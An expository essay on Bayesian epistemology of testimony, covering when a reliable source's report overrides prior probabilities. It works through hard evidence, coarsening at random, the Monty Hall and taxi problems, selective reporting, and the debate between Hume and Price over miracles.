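# Treating a reliable source's report as certain: how testimony overrides prior probabilities

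## What does it mean to treat a report as hard evidence?

Philosophers use *testimony* for any case in which one party tells another that something is so, such as a witness speaking in court, a stranger giving directions, or a laboratory returning a test result. The *report* is the event of the source saying something, and the *content* is what the source says. The hearer usually knows that the report took place and wants to know whether the content is true.

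Someone who receives a report often already has a view on whether it is true. Suppose a doctor thinks her patient is unlikely to have a certain rare condition, and then a laboratory she trusts completely reports that he has it. Most people would expect her to believe the laboratory and drop her earlier doubt. Bayesian epistemology, the branch of the theory of knowledge that treats belief as a matter of degree, uses probability theory to describe this response exactly, determine when it is correct, and work out how it affects the doctor's other beliefs.

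### Degrees of belief and conditioning

A degree of belief is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident an agent is that a statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a rough interpretation of the number in terms of bets. A doctor whose degree of belief is 0.05 that her patient has the condition should be willing to pay up to $5 for a ticket that pays $100 if he has it. Bayesians hold that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and bets provide one argument for this. Someone who believes a statement to degree 0.75 and its negation to degree 0.30 will pay $75 and $30 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays $100, and so will lose $5 whatever happens. The link to betting is loose, because a person who hates gambling may be very confident and still refuse the ticket. Some Bayesians argue from the accuracy of beliefs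 instead.

An agent's degrees of belief before she takes in a piece of evidence are her *prior*, and those she holds afterwards are her *posterior*. The standard rule for getting from one to the other is *conditioning*. If she learns E, her new probability for any statement A is

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E),

which has a value only if P(E) was above zero. In practice she sets every possibility that conflicts with E to zero, then multiplies the remaining ones by a common factor so that they again add up to 1. The common factor keeps the ratios between the remaining possibilities as they were. If she thought one of them twice as likely as another, and E is true in both, then E gives her no reason to change that.

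The doctor thinks her patient has condition X with probability 0.05. She has not yet checked for a symptom, Y, which has a probability of 0.8 if he has X and 0.1 if he does not. Her probability for Y is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.135. Suppose for the moment that she simply learns that he has X.

| Possibility | Before | After learning X |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| X without Y | 0.01 | 0.2 |
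| Y without X | 0.095 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.855 | 0 |

Her probabilities in the bottom two rows, which totaled 95%, drop to zero. Those in the top two each rise twentyfold, so their ratio stays four to one.

### From the report to its content

The doctor has read the laboratory's letter but has not looked inside the patient. *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (Beddor 2026) sets out a version of conditioning in which an agent conditions on the strongest statement she has learned. Here, that statement is that the laboratory reported X. Call this event R. To work out how probable X is given R, she needs two more numbers. The *hit rate* is the probability that the source reports X if X is true, P(R | X). The *false-report rate* is the probability that it reports X if X is false, P(R | not X). *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn 2020) explains that these two rates determine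 the report's strength as evidence. Doctors call a test's hit rate its sensitivity, and the false-report rate is one minus its specificity.

Bayes' rule combines them with the prior. It is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds of a statement are its probability divided by the probability of its negation:

odds of X after the report = odds of X before × (hit rate / false-report rate).

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. With a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-report rate of 0.01, it is 90. The doctor's prior odds are 1 to 19, so her posterior odds are 90 to 19, a probability of about 0.83. With an ordinary good source like this one, the posterior still depends on the prior as well as the report. If the patient's prior probability were only 0.0005, the same letter from the same laboratory would raise it to about 0.04.

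Now let the false-report rate be zero. The likelihood ratio then has no finite value, so it is easier to use the form of the theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) presents for cases where both rates are available. Writing p for the prior, h for the hit rate and f for the false-report rate:

P(X | R) = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

When f is zero, the second term in the denominator disappears, leaving p × h divided by itself, which is 1. The prior cancels whether it was 0.05, 0.0005 or one in a billion, as long as p and h are both above zero. If an agent had given X a probability of exactly zero, the formula would divide zero by zero, so conditioning would not define a new probability for X.

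A report treated as certain overrides the prior by ruling out every possibility that conflicts with it. Before the letter arrived, the doctor had put 95% of her probability on possibilities without X. The laboratory could not have written what it did in any of them, so the letter leaves her with no doubt about X.

The hit rate cancels too. A source counts here as *fully reliable* if the agent takes its false-report rate to be zero, even if it misses many true cases. A laboratory that detects only one case in ten, but never reports X falsely, still makes the doctor certain of X when it reports X. When it reports nothing, her probability for X falls only from 0.05 to about 0.045. Merdes and colleagues describe a stricter ideal, taken from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, of a source that says a hypothesis is true when it is true and false when it is false. The absence of a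 report from such a source would be as informative as a report, but a source doesn't have to meet this ideal for its positive reports to make the agent certain.

### What the report does not override

The doctor's probability for the symptom, Y, rises from 0.135 to 0.8, although the laboratory wrote nothing about the symptom. Before the letter came, she already gave Y a probability of 0.8 given X, and conditioning on X doesn't change that conditional probability. The letter made her certain of X, so her probability for Y became 0.8.

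Suppose two of her colleagues also accept the letter as certain. The first thinks X is much more likely than she does, 0.5 instead of 0.05, but agrees with her about how often the condition produces the symptom. His probability for Y starts at 0.45. After the letter, both of them are at 0.8 and no longer disagree. The second colleague shares her prior for X but thinks that only 30% of people with the condition show the symptom, so he ends at 0.3. Trusting the laboratory more wouldn't bring him and her closer on Y, because they disagree about how often the condition produces the symptom.

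The calculation assumes that the laboratory is no more likely to detect X in patients who have the symptom than in those who do not. If it were more likely to, the letter would also provide some evidence about Y, and the doctor would have to account for the laboratory's *reporting protocol*, the rule a source uses to decide what to report in each possible situation.

### The formal definition

Researchers who build probabilistic software call evidence of this sort *hard*. Ben Mrad, Delcroix and colleagues (2015), in *An explication of uncertain evidence in Bayesian networks*, define it for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with a node for each variable, arrows for the dependencies between them, and a table of conditional probabilities at every node. A *hard finding* on a variable with m possible values is a list of m numbers that has a single 1, at the position of the observed value,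 and zeros everywhere else. It fixes the variable at that value, so that

P(X = x | e) = 1,

where e is the finding. *Hard evidence* is a set of hard findings, and the agent's new degrees of belief are her old ones conditional on that set. Ben Mrad and colleagues keep it apart from uncertain evidence, such as the reading of an imperfect sensor.

In the doctor's network, one arrow runs from the condition to the symptom and another from the condition to the laboratory's report. She can always safely enter the report as a hard finding, since she has the letter in her hand, and the two rates then determine how much the probability of the condition changes. Treating the report as hard evidence for its content means entering the hard finding at the condition itself, which removes the laboratory from the calculation.

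If the false-report rate is zero, both routes give a probability of 1 for the condition and 0.8 for the symptom. If the hit rate is 0.9 and the false-report rate is 0.01, the route through the report gives 0.83 for the condition and 0.68 for the symptom, while the direct route still gives 1 and 0.8. An agent who takes the direct route with a very reliable but fallible source is therefore more confident in X than her evidence supports, and this distorts her probabilities for everything connected with X.

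Treating the report as certain also makes it hard for the doctor to change her mind. A statement with probability 1 keeps that probability however often the agent conditions on something else. If a second laboratory later writes that the patient does not have X, the doctor has already ruled out every possibility in which that is true, so she must conclude that the second laboratory is wrong. Beddor gives the example of Ira, who is certain from the start that the moon is made of green cheese. If Ira updates by conditioning, he must stay certain in the face of any counterevidence that is logically consistent with his belief. Conditioning preserves his certainty just as it preserves the doctor's, even though he has no basis for his and hers came from a good laboratory.

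### Three meanings of "reliable"

People call a source reliable for different reasons. One is that it seldom says what is false, so its false-report rate is low. Another is that it is usually right when it speaks. Dunn (2014), in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, calls this the truth-ratio, the share of truths among all the statements in question. Most epistemologists have measured reliability this way when they treat belief as all-or-nothing. A third reason is that a source that gives probabilities, such as a weather forecaster, is *calibrated*. This means its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the statements to which it gives 0.7 turn out true.

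How often a source's positive reports are right depends on how common the condition is, as well as on the source's false-report rate. If the laboratory with a false-report rate of 0.01 tests a population in which one person in 2,000 has the condition, only about 4% of its positive reports are right, because the few errors among the many healthy people outnumber the true cases. A source can also be usually right despite a high false-report rate. On a ward where 98 patients out of 100 have X, a source that reports X for everybody is right 98% of the time, but its false-report rate is 1. Its likelihood ratio is also 1, so its reports give no information about any particular patient.

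Calibration differs from both. Dunn imagines a process that responds to blue patches in trees by giving a probability of 0.95 that a blue jay is there, and is right 95% of the time. Another responds to red patches by giving a probability of 0.7 that a cardinal is there, and is right 70% of the time, since berries are red as well. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they differ on the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the truth. Lower is better, and the first scores 0.0475 while the second scores 0.21. A third process that responds to the same blue patches with a probability of only 0.6 for a blue jay scores 0.17. That is better than the cardinal process, even though the third process makes poor use of an excellent cue and the cardinal process does as well as its cue allows. Dunn concludes that calibration is the better measure of reliability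 for graded beliefs. Even so, a perfectly calibrated forecast can be uninformative. If 5% of a population have a condition, a forecaster who gives every patient a probability of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but adds nothing to what the doctor knew.

The three meanings coincide when a source is 100% reliable. A source with a false-report rate of zero is certain to be right whenever it reports X, and the converse holds as long as the agent thought X might be false. A calibrated source that gives X a probability of 1 is also right whenever it does so. Below 100% the meanings differ, so an agent who hears that a source is "99% reliable" should ask which of the three the figure measures before using it in Bayes' rule.

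### Grounds for trust

The agent needs some basis for the rates she assigns. Where she can compare past reports with what turned out to be true, as with pregnancy tests, she can count the errors, though no finite run of correct reports shows that the error rate is exactly zero. She has no such record for an unfamiliar source. Merdes and colleagues simulated two prominent models in which an agent judges a source by how well its reports fit her existing beliefs, and found that neither could accurately estimate reliability from scratch.

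Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a hearer needs independent grounds for believing a report. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces the dispute to David Hume, who held that we properly believe testimony only because we have observed that reports usually conform to the facts, and Thomas Reid, who replied that children properly trust others before they have any such experience. Hume's successors, the *reductionists*, require positive, non-testimonial reasons to think the speaker reliable. Otherwise, they argue, a reader could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger she had no particular cause to doubt. Their opponents, the *non-reductionists*, whose case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* also sets out, answer that few people could meet this demand. Checking Alice's word against Bill's only raises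 the question of whether Bill is reliable, small children have checked almost nobody, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer. Non-reductionists therefore give the hearer a presumptive right to believe what she is told unless she has reason to think it false. Hybrid views ask for reasons from adults but not from young children, or accept weaker reasons from the hearer if the speaker is in fact reliable. None of these positions justifies treating a report as certain, because assuming a false-report rate of zero prevents any contrary evidence from counting. Past experience supports only a low rate, and the non-reductionist's presumption lapses when contrary evidence comes in.

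## When may an agent update on what was said, not on the fact that it was said?

Conditioning on a report's content instead of on the report itself is a shortcut, which worked for the doctor because her laboratory detected condition X equally well with and without the symptom. Suppose the laboratory still never reports X falsely, but detects 90% of X cases with the symptom and only 40% of those without it. Multiplying her priors for X with and without the symptom, 0.04 and 0.01, by these detection rates gives 0.036 and 0.004. After the letter, her probability for the symptom should therefore be 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.004) = 0.9, but the shortcut still gives 0.8.

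Both calculations make her certain of X, and they differ only on the symptom.

### When the shortcut is safe

Call each full description of the relevant facts a *situation*, w. Let R be the report and C its content. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the report gives

P(w | R) = P(w) × P(R | w) / P(R).

Conditioning on the content gives P(w) / P(C) if C is true in w, and zero otherwise. Leave aside situations with a prior of zero. The two results then agree in every situation, and so on every statement, exactly when

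P(R | w) = P(R) / P(C) wherever C is true, and P(R | w) = 0 everywhere else.

The right-hand side of the first equation is the same number in every situation, so the report must be equally probable in every situation where its content is true, and impossible in every other. A fully reliable source meets the second requirement by definition, but the first also restricts how the source chooses among the true things it could say. The size of the probability doesn't matter, so a source that speaks only one time in ten will do, as long as whether it speaks doesn't depend on which of the C situations is actual.

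Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*. The source knows the exact situation but reports it more coarsely, as a set of situations that includes it. Heitjan and Rubin formulated the condition in 1991 for incomplete data. Grünwald and Halpern use it in *Updating Probabilities* to explain a family of old puzzles. They distinguish a "naive" space, which lists only the ways the world might be, from a "sophisticated" one, which also includes what the source would say in each case. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer, but that space may be enormous or hard to specify. Even a naive space that records which of 100 people have a disease contains 2^100 possibilities.

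An agent can always safely update only on what was said if the source must report truthfully from a fixed set of statements, no two of which can be true together. A laboratory reporting a patient's blood group, for example, has only one true answer to give. An honest answer to a yes-or-no question works the same way, provided the agent chose the question. The method is also safe if chance picks one of several such sources, independently of the facts, and the agent sees its report. It can fail when the source could truthfully give several reports and chooses one based on what it knows.

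### The Monty Hall problem

The best-known example comes from a game show. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two, and the contestant thinks each door is equally likely to hide the car. She picks door 1. The host, Monty Hall, knows where the car is. He opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch to door 2. Fallis and Lewis recount in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that even many well-trained mathematicians have insisted that switching makes no difference.

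On the usual reading of the rules, the host must open a door that is neither the contestant's nor the one with the car, and he picks at random when both of the other doors hide goats. The content of his report is that door 3 has no car. Conditioning on that leaves doors 1 and 2 at 1/2 each.

To condition on the report instead, the contestant asks how likely the host was to open door 3 and show a goat, given each possible location of the car. If the car is behind door 1, he had a free choice, so the probability is 1/2. If it is behind door 2, he had to open door 3, so the probability is 1. If it is behind door 3, the probability is 0. Multiplying these by the priors gives 1/6, 1/3 and 0. Dividing by their sum, 1/2, gives 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for door 2, so she should switch.

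Under a different protocol, a new host opens door 2 or door 3 at random, so he could have revealed the car. The contestant sees exactly what she saw before, door 3 open and a goat behind it.

| Car behind | Prior | Chance of the report, usual host | Posterior | Chance of the report, random host | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
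| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the random host, the report was equally probable in both situations where its content is true, so the shortcut gives the right answer. The usual host's leaving door 2 closed suggests the car is there because he avoids the car, which the random host doesn't do. Fallis and Lewis point out that someone who gets 1/2 in the random game merely by crossing out door 3 is right for a bad reason, since she never checked whether the evidence favored one of the remaining doors.

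Another argument also shows that 1/2 is wrong for the usual host. If he had opened door 2 instead, the shortcut would again have raised the probability of door 1 to 1/2. The contestant would then know before he opened a door that her probability would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever one he chose, so it should have been 1/2 already. The statistician Glenn Shafer makes this point in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* with an older puzzle of the same structure. A prisoner knows that one of three men will be executed, and persuades a guard to name one of the other two who will go free. If the prisoner conditions on the content of the answer, his chance of survival drops from 2/3 to 1/2 whichever man the guard names.

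The usual host cannot choose between the doors in a way that makes the shortcut right whichever one he opens. He is certain to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2, so coarsening at random requires that he also be certain to open door 3 when the car is behind door 1. If he is, 1/2 is correct when he opens door 3. But he then opens door 2 only if the car is behind door 3, so a contestant who sees door 2 open should be sure the car is behind door 3, while the shortcut still gives that a probability of 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern prove more generally that if a source always makes one of two overlapping reports, and might make either, the shortcut cannot be right for both unless the agent was already certain whether the overlap is true.

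Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, give a formula that covers any host. With equal priors and a contestant who picks door 1, let a be the probability that the host opens door 3 and shows a goat when the car is behind door 1, and b the same probability when it is behind door 2. The chance of winning by staying with door 1 is then a / (a + b). If the host opens a door only when the contestant's first choice was right, b = 0, and anyone who accepts his offer to switch always loses.

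### Truthful but selective sources

The host has no stake in what the contestant believes, but many sources do. In Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The law requires him to say only true things, but he can leave things out. If there are enough signs of whether the box holds a diamond, and his listener conditions on each one he mentions, he can make her believe whatever he likes.

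In a simpler case from Yudkowsky, a coin lands heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, and the listener thinks the two equally likely. The speaker flips it ten times and says, truthfully, that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Each head is twice as probable if the coin favors heads, so conditioning on the content gives odds of 8 to 1 that it does, a probability of 0.89. Yudkowsky says the right answer could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker selected those flips. Here are three ways the speaker might have selected them.

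| The speaker's protocol | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin favors heads |
|---|---|---|
| Chose flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance and would have reported them however they landed | 8 | 0.89 |
| Names three heads, picked at random from all the heads, if there are at least three | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| Names every head | 1/16 | 0.06 |

A speaker who wants the listener to believe the coin favors heads might well follow the protocol in the middle row. He can find three heads to name in 99.7% of runs if the coin favors heads and in 70% if it favors tails, so finding them is only weak evidence that it favors heads. In the bottom row, the listener can infer from the speaker's silence about the other seven flips that they were all tails, and three heads in ten flips is evidence against the coin favoring heads. All three speakers are fully reliable about the flips, so in every case the listener should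 be certain that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads.

A second speaker with the opposite interest can correct much of the distortion from selective reporting, which is the theory behind having both a prosecution and a defense in court. Suppose the second speaker names three tails whenever there are at least three, but this time names only two. The other eight flips must have been heads, and the probability that the coin favors heads rises to 0.98. Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. A listener who already knows the best evidence for her own side has no reason to assume that an opponent's selective case hides more of it, and the facts he cites still count.

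### When the agent does not know the protocol

Shafer argued in 1985 that an agent may condition on information only if her model includes a protocol that lists it among the things she might learn. Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, pictures the protocol as a branching tree. With three yes-or-no observations, the tree has eight complete paths, which form 256 sets, but only 15 points, counting its start and its ends. The agent can only be at one of those points, so she will never have reason to condition on most of the 256 sets. Shafer says the old betting argument for conditioning works only when there is such a tree. Schoenfield (2017) concludes in *Conditionalization Does Not Maximize Expected Accuracy* that an agent who learns P generally maximizes the expected accuracy of her beliefs by conditioning on the statement that she learned P.

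Bayesians commonly reply that an agent should condition on everything she has learned, including the fact that she learned it. Shafer answers that this already commits them to a probability model of the whole learning process, and that saying so openly makes it obvious that they often can't supply one. Neufeld and Finnestad (2021), in *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners*, retell his card example. A dealer gives a colleague two cards from a pack that holds only the aces and deuces of hearts and spades. The probability that she has both aces is 1/6. If he asks whether she has an ace and she says yes, it rises to 1/5. If he asks instead whether she has the ace of hearts and she says yes, it rises to 1/3. But suppose he asks whether she has an ace, and she says yes and adds that she has the ace of hearts. The probability now depends on how she decides what to volunteer, which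 few dealers could model. If she always names an ace she holds, choosing at random when she has both, it is 1/5. If she mentions the ace of hearts whenever she has it, it is 1/3, and if she volunteers it only when she holds both aces, it is 1.

Experience with the source may not settle the question either. Grünwald and Halpern describe a drug trial in which some patients drop out before the final measurement. The simplest analysis assumes that the drug affected them as it did those who stayed, which is coarsening at random again. They cite a theorem that, if there are finitely many possible reports, any frequencies of reports are compatible with coarsening at random. An agent who sees only the reports, not the facts behind them, therefore cannot refute the assumption from their frequencies.

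If a source never says anything false, an agent can give the content of its report probability 1 without knowing how the source chooses what to say. Only her other beliefs are in doubt. In the Monty Hall problem, suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. She knows that he must show her a goat behind an unchosen door, but not how he picks when he has a choice. If d is the probability that he opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1, her probability for door 1 should be d / (1 + d), which can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) works through four answers using the three prisoners problem, where the arithmetic is the same.

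The most popular choice is to set d at 1/2, which gives 1/3. Gong and Meng object that nothing in the story supports this value over any other. It is an assumption, but a weaker one than it looks, because a contestant who is unsure of d needs only its average. If she has no more reason to expect the host to favor one door than the other, that average is 1/2.

Two of the other answers fail outright. Dempster's rule, an updating method from the theory of belief functions, gives 1/2, which amounts to assuming that the host was certain to open door 3 if he was free to. If he had opened door 2, using the rule would have amounted to assuming that he was certain to open door 2, and he cannot have been certain to do both. The Geometric rule, a rival method, gives 0, which amounts to assuming that the host was certain not to open door 3 if he had a choice. It would give the same answer for door 2,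 and he cannot have been certain to avoid both.

The remaining answer is to keep the whole interval from 0 to 1/2. De Cooman and Zaffalon (2014) defend this approach in *Updating with incomplete observations*. They treat every protocol consistent with the rules as possible and accept only the conclusions that hold under all of them. Since door 1 never gets more than 1/2, switching is never worse than staying, but it isn't strictly better under every protocol, so they find no strict preference for it. The drawback is that this rule can leave a question undecided. In a standard artificial example about lung disease, a patient smokes and has an abnormal X-ray, and other findings are missing. Ordinary updating gives lung cancer a probability of about 0.65, while their rule doesn't favor either cancer or no cancer. Gong and Meng add a stranger consequence, called *dilation*. The contestant's probability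 for door 1 starts at exactly 1/3 and widens to the interval from 0 to 1/2 whichever door the host opens, so she knows beforehand that his report will make her probability for her own door less precise.

An agent who wants a single probability without guessing the protocol can prepare for the worst one. In *Robust Probability Updating*, van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015) treat the update as a game in which the source chooses its protocol to make the agent's predictions as bad as possible. For Monty Hall, the best defense is to give door 1 a probability of 1/3 and door 2 a probability of 2/3. In another example, someone rolls a fair die and can report either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. On hearing the first report, an agent who conditions on the content gives each of the four numbers 1/4. If a logarithmic score measures her predictions, the worst-case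 answer is 1/3 each for 1 and 2 and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, because a roll of 3 or 4 might have led to the other report. Van Ommen and colleagues grant that sources rarely try to be as uninformative as possible, but their method guarantees that the expected loss will not exceed a fixed limit, whatever the protocol. Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, likewise holds that the best reason to switch comes from game theory, not Bayes' theorem. A contestant who always switches wins whenever her first pick was wrong, which happens two times in three however the host chooses between two goats.

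This guarantee depends on the host being required to open a door and offer a switch. Mueser and Granberg consider a host who may choose not to make the offer and who wants to save the car. He does best by offering the switch relatively more often when the first choice was right, and a contestant facing such a host can reasonably stay put. So even an agent who plans for the worst has to decide which protocols are possible, based on what she knows about the source's duties and interests.

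Shafer relaxes his demand for everyday evidence, where nobody could write down the possible protocols. He accepts that conditioning on the content can be persuasive if neither the agent nor her source chose the information in a systematically biased way. The guard fails this test because he will never tell the prisoner who asked him, "You are safe." Shafer admits that he cannot make the test much more precise, since the obvious way would be to specify a chance mechanism for choosing the information, which would again be a protocol.

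## How reliable must a source be to outweigh a low prior?

Most sources sometimes report things that are false. A report from such a source makes its content more likely than not if the posterior odds are above 1. With p, h and f again standing for the prior, the hit rate and the false-report rate, the odds form of Bayes' rule turns this into the condition

f < h × p / (1 − p).

Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, derives an equivalent inequality. If the prior is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the false-report rate must be below roughly the prior times the hit rate. Near certainty requires a much lower rate. The table gives the highest acceptable false-report rate for a source that never misses a true case.

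| Prior | For a posterior of 0.5 | For 0.95 | For 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 19 | 1 in 361 | 1 in 1,881 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 999 | 1 in 18,981 | 1 in 98,901 |
| One in a million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 19 million | 1 in 99 million |

A high hit rate can't make up for a false-report rate that is too high. Raising the hit rate from 0.5 to its maximum of 1 only doubles the posterior odds, while cutting the false-report rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies them by 100. A report from a source that catches 99% of true cases but reports 20% of false ones raises a prior of 0.01 to only about 0.05.

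Biedermann (2025), in *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*, calls it the "accuracy fallacy" to read a source's hit rate as the probability that a particular report is correct. In his example, a forensic examiner with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-report rate of 0.05 reports that two samples have matching features. With a prior of 0.109, the probability that the report is correct is 0.69.

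### The taxi problem

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised the best-known problem of this kind. In a city, 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue. One night a taxi has an accident and drives off, and a witness says it was blue. The court tests him in similar light and finds that, for taxis of either color, he names the right color 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time. How likely is it that the taxi was blue?

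If taxis of both colors are equally prone to accidents, the prior odds of blue are 15 to 85. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, so the posterior odds are 60 to 85, a probability of 0.41. In 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly identify 12 blue taxis and mistake 17 green ones for blue. His report nearly triples the probability of blue, but the taxi was still more likely green.

The witness is right 80% of the time overall, but he is right 96% of the time when he says "green" (68 cases out of 71) and only 41% of the time when he says "blue." His overall accuracy would have to be above 85% for a report of "blue" to make blue more likely than not.

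Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, found that the median answer to this problem was 80%. About 36% of her subjects gave exactly that figure, and only about 10% came close to 41%. The pattern held when she changed the order of the information, the proportions of taxis and the witness's accuracy. Bar-Hillel concluded that people ignore the proportions because they think them irrelevant, and that they use such figures when they can see a causal link to the case. Dewitt, Fenton and colleagues (2020) report in *Propensities and Second Order Uncertainty* that later research supports her. People are less likely to ignore the background figures when these show that one company's drivers have more accidents than when they show only that the company has more taxis.

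### A lottery report

It can be reasonable to believe an ordinary newspaper's report of a very improbable event, though the taxi problem might suggest otherwise. Suppose a lottery has 10,000 tickets, and a newspaper prints the correct winning number 99% of the time. This week it prints 267. The prior probability that ticket 267 won was only 0.0001, far below the newspaper's error rate of 0.01. Even so, a reader who holds that ticket can be 99% sure she has won, as long as the newspaper's errors are spread evenly over the losing tickets.

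Now suppose she has not seen the newspaper and asks a clerk whether ticket 267 won. The clerk answers such questions correctly 99% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. He says yes. Her probability of having won is now only about 0.01. Imagine a million draws in which she consults each source:

| Source | Ticket 267 won, and the source reports it | Ticket 267 lost, but the source reports that it won | Posterior |
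|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper naming the winner | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Clerk answering yes or no | 99 | 9,999 | 0.01 |

Both sources are 99% accurate and have a hit rate of 0.99, but they differ in how often they wrongly report that ticket 267 won. When the newspaper misprints the winning number, the result could be any of 9,999 wrong numbers, so its false-report rate for ticket 267 is one in a million. The clerk can be wrong about a losing ticket only by saying yes, so his false-report rate is the full 1%.

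The newspaper's advantage disappears if its errors are biased toward her ticket's number. If one error in every hundred came out as 267, the newspaper would wrongly print that number about 100 times in a million draws, and her posterior would fall to about 0.50, even though the overall error rate would still be 1%.

She can also make up for the clerk's weakness by asking more clerks. Each yes multiplies her odds by 99 if the clerks are independent, meaning one clerk's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to repeat it. A second yes raises her probability from about 0.01 to about 0.50, and a third to about 0.99.

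Asking more clerks helps much less if their errors are not independent. Suppose that in one of every thousand draws that 267 loses, a misprinted notice convinces every clerk that it won. However many clerks she asks, a unanimous yes has a false-report rate of at least 0.001, so it cannot raise her probability of having won above about 0.09.

### Hume's maxim and Price's reply

Philosophers have argued over such cases since 1748, when Hume published his essay "Of Miracles." Its central maxim is that no testimony can establish a miracle unless it would be "more miraculous" for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. Hume thought that we learn from experience how trustworthy a kind of testimony is and how unusual an event is, and that a wise person weighs one against the other.

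Millican's *Earman on Hume on Miracles* turns Hume's maxim into a formula. If a kind of testimony is wrong with probability e, whatever it is about, and an event has prior probability p, then the chance of a true report of the event is p(1 − e) and the chance of a false one is (1 − p)e. A true report is more likely than a false one exactly when e is smaller than p. On this reading, Hume's maxim requires the testimony's error rate to be lower than the event's prior probability.

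This is exactly right for some sources. Millican imagines a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test gives the correct answer 99.9% of the time, whether or not the person has the condition. If a billion people took it, there would be 999 true positives and 999,999 false positives. Someone who tests positive therefore has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition. Millican credits Hume with recognizing, more than two centuries before Kahneman and Tversky, that people must take background frequencies into account.

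Richard Price, the minister who had Bayes' essay on probability published after Bayes died, replied to Hume in 1767. He argued that testimony is false only when the witness lies or is mistaken, and that an event's improbability does not in itself make either more likely. If an honest witness is wrong one time in ten, Price argued, his report gives any event a probability of 0.9, however improbable it was before. He pointed out that readers do not trust a newspaper's lottery results less when the lottery has more tickets. By Hume's maxim, they should reject the report that ticket 267 won, because the newspaper's 1% error rate is a hundred times the ticket's chance of winning.

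The lottery shows that Hume's maxim is wrong as a general rule, but Price's own rule is wrong too. Earman (2000), in *Hume's Abject Failure*, compares two cases that Price mentioned and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later analyzed. In both, the witness is wrong one time in ten. If she reports that ticket 79 won a lottery, and her errors favor no particular number, the probability that she is right is 0.9 for any number of tickets. But if she reports that a ball drawn from an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones is white, the probability that she is right is only 1 in 112. Adding tickets or black balls makes the reported event less likely, but adding tickets also makes a mistaken witness less likely to name ticket 79, while adding black balls doesn't make her any less likely to mistake a black ball for a white one.

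People can often believe reports like the urn one anyway, because the witness's false-report rate is very low. In *Hume on Testimony to the Miraculous*, Langtry argues against Hume that we may believe a normally reliable witness who says that someone drew the ace of spades from a pack whose other 51 cards are all queens of hearts. The inequality supports him if the witness would mistake a queen of hearts for the ace of spades less than about once in 51 draws. Anyone with a clear view can easily meet that standard, though a witness in fog might not.

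### Earman's attack and Millican's defense

Earman accepts that Price overstated his case, but he criticizes Hume much more harshly. He reads Hume's maxim as the tautology that testimony makes a miracle credible only if, given the testimony, the miracle is more probable than not.

Earman also denies that uniform past experience can rule a miracle out. That would require a prior of zero, and scientists don't reason that way. They have spent years and large sums looking for proton decay, which nobody has ever observed. If the prior is above zero, a low enough false-report rate can outweigh it, although any witness who might err or lie could report something too improbable to believe on her word alone. Testimony could therefore make a miracle credible in principle, but this does not show that any actual witness has been reliable enough.

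Millican answers that Earman has misread the maxim. Hume writes of testimony "considered apart and in itself," so he must mean to assess the testimony and the event separately before weighing them against each other. The wording supports Millican. Also, a rule that compares an error rate with a prior is not a tautology, since the lottery example shows that it can be false.

Millican accepts that Hume's maxim is false, and *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (Millican 2025) explains why with a daily draw that has four possible outcomes. Outcome A is a hundred times as likely as B, B a hundred times as likely as C, and C a hundred times as likely as D. A newspaper reports the result correctly 97% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three outcomes. Its reports of A are right 99.99% of the time, those of B 49%, those of C about 1% and those of D less than 0.01%. Hume was therefore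 right that reports of less probable outcomes are less credible in a case like this, but his maxim sets the wrong threshold. B has a prior of about 1%, so the maxim would require an error rate below 1%, yet a rate of 3% already brings reports of B almost to even odds. The maxim is off by a factor of three because a wrong report can name any of three outcomes. In the lottery with 10,000 tickets, it is off by a factor of 9,999.

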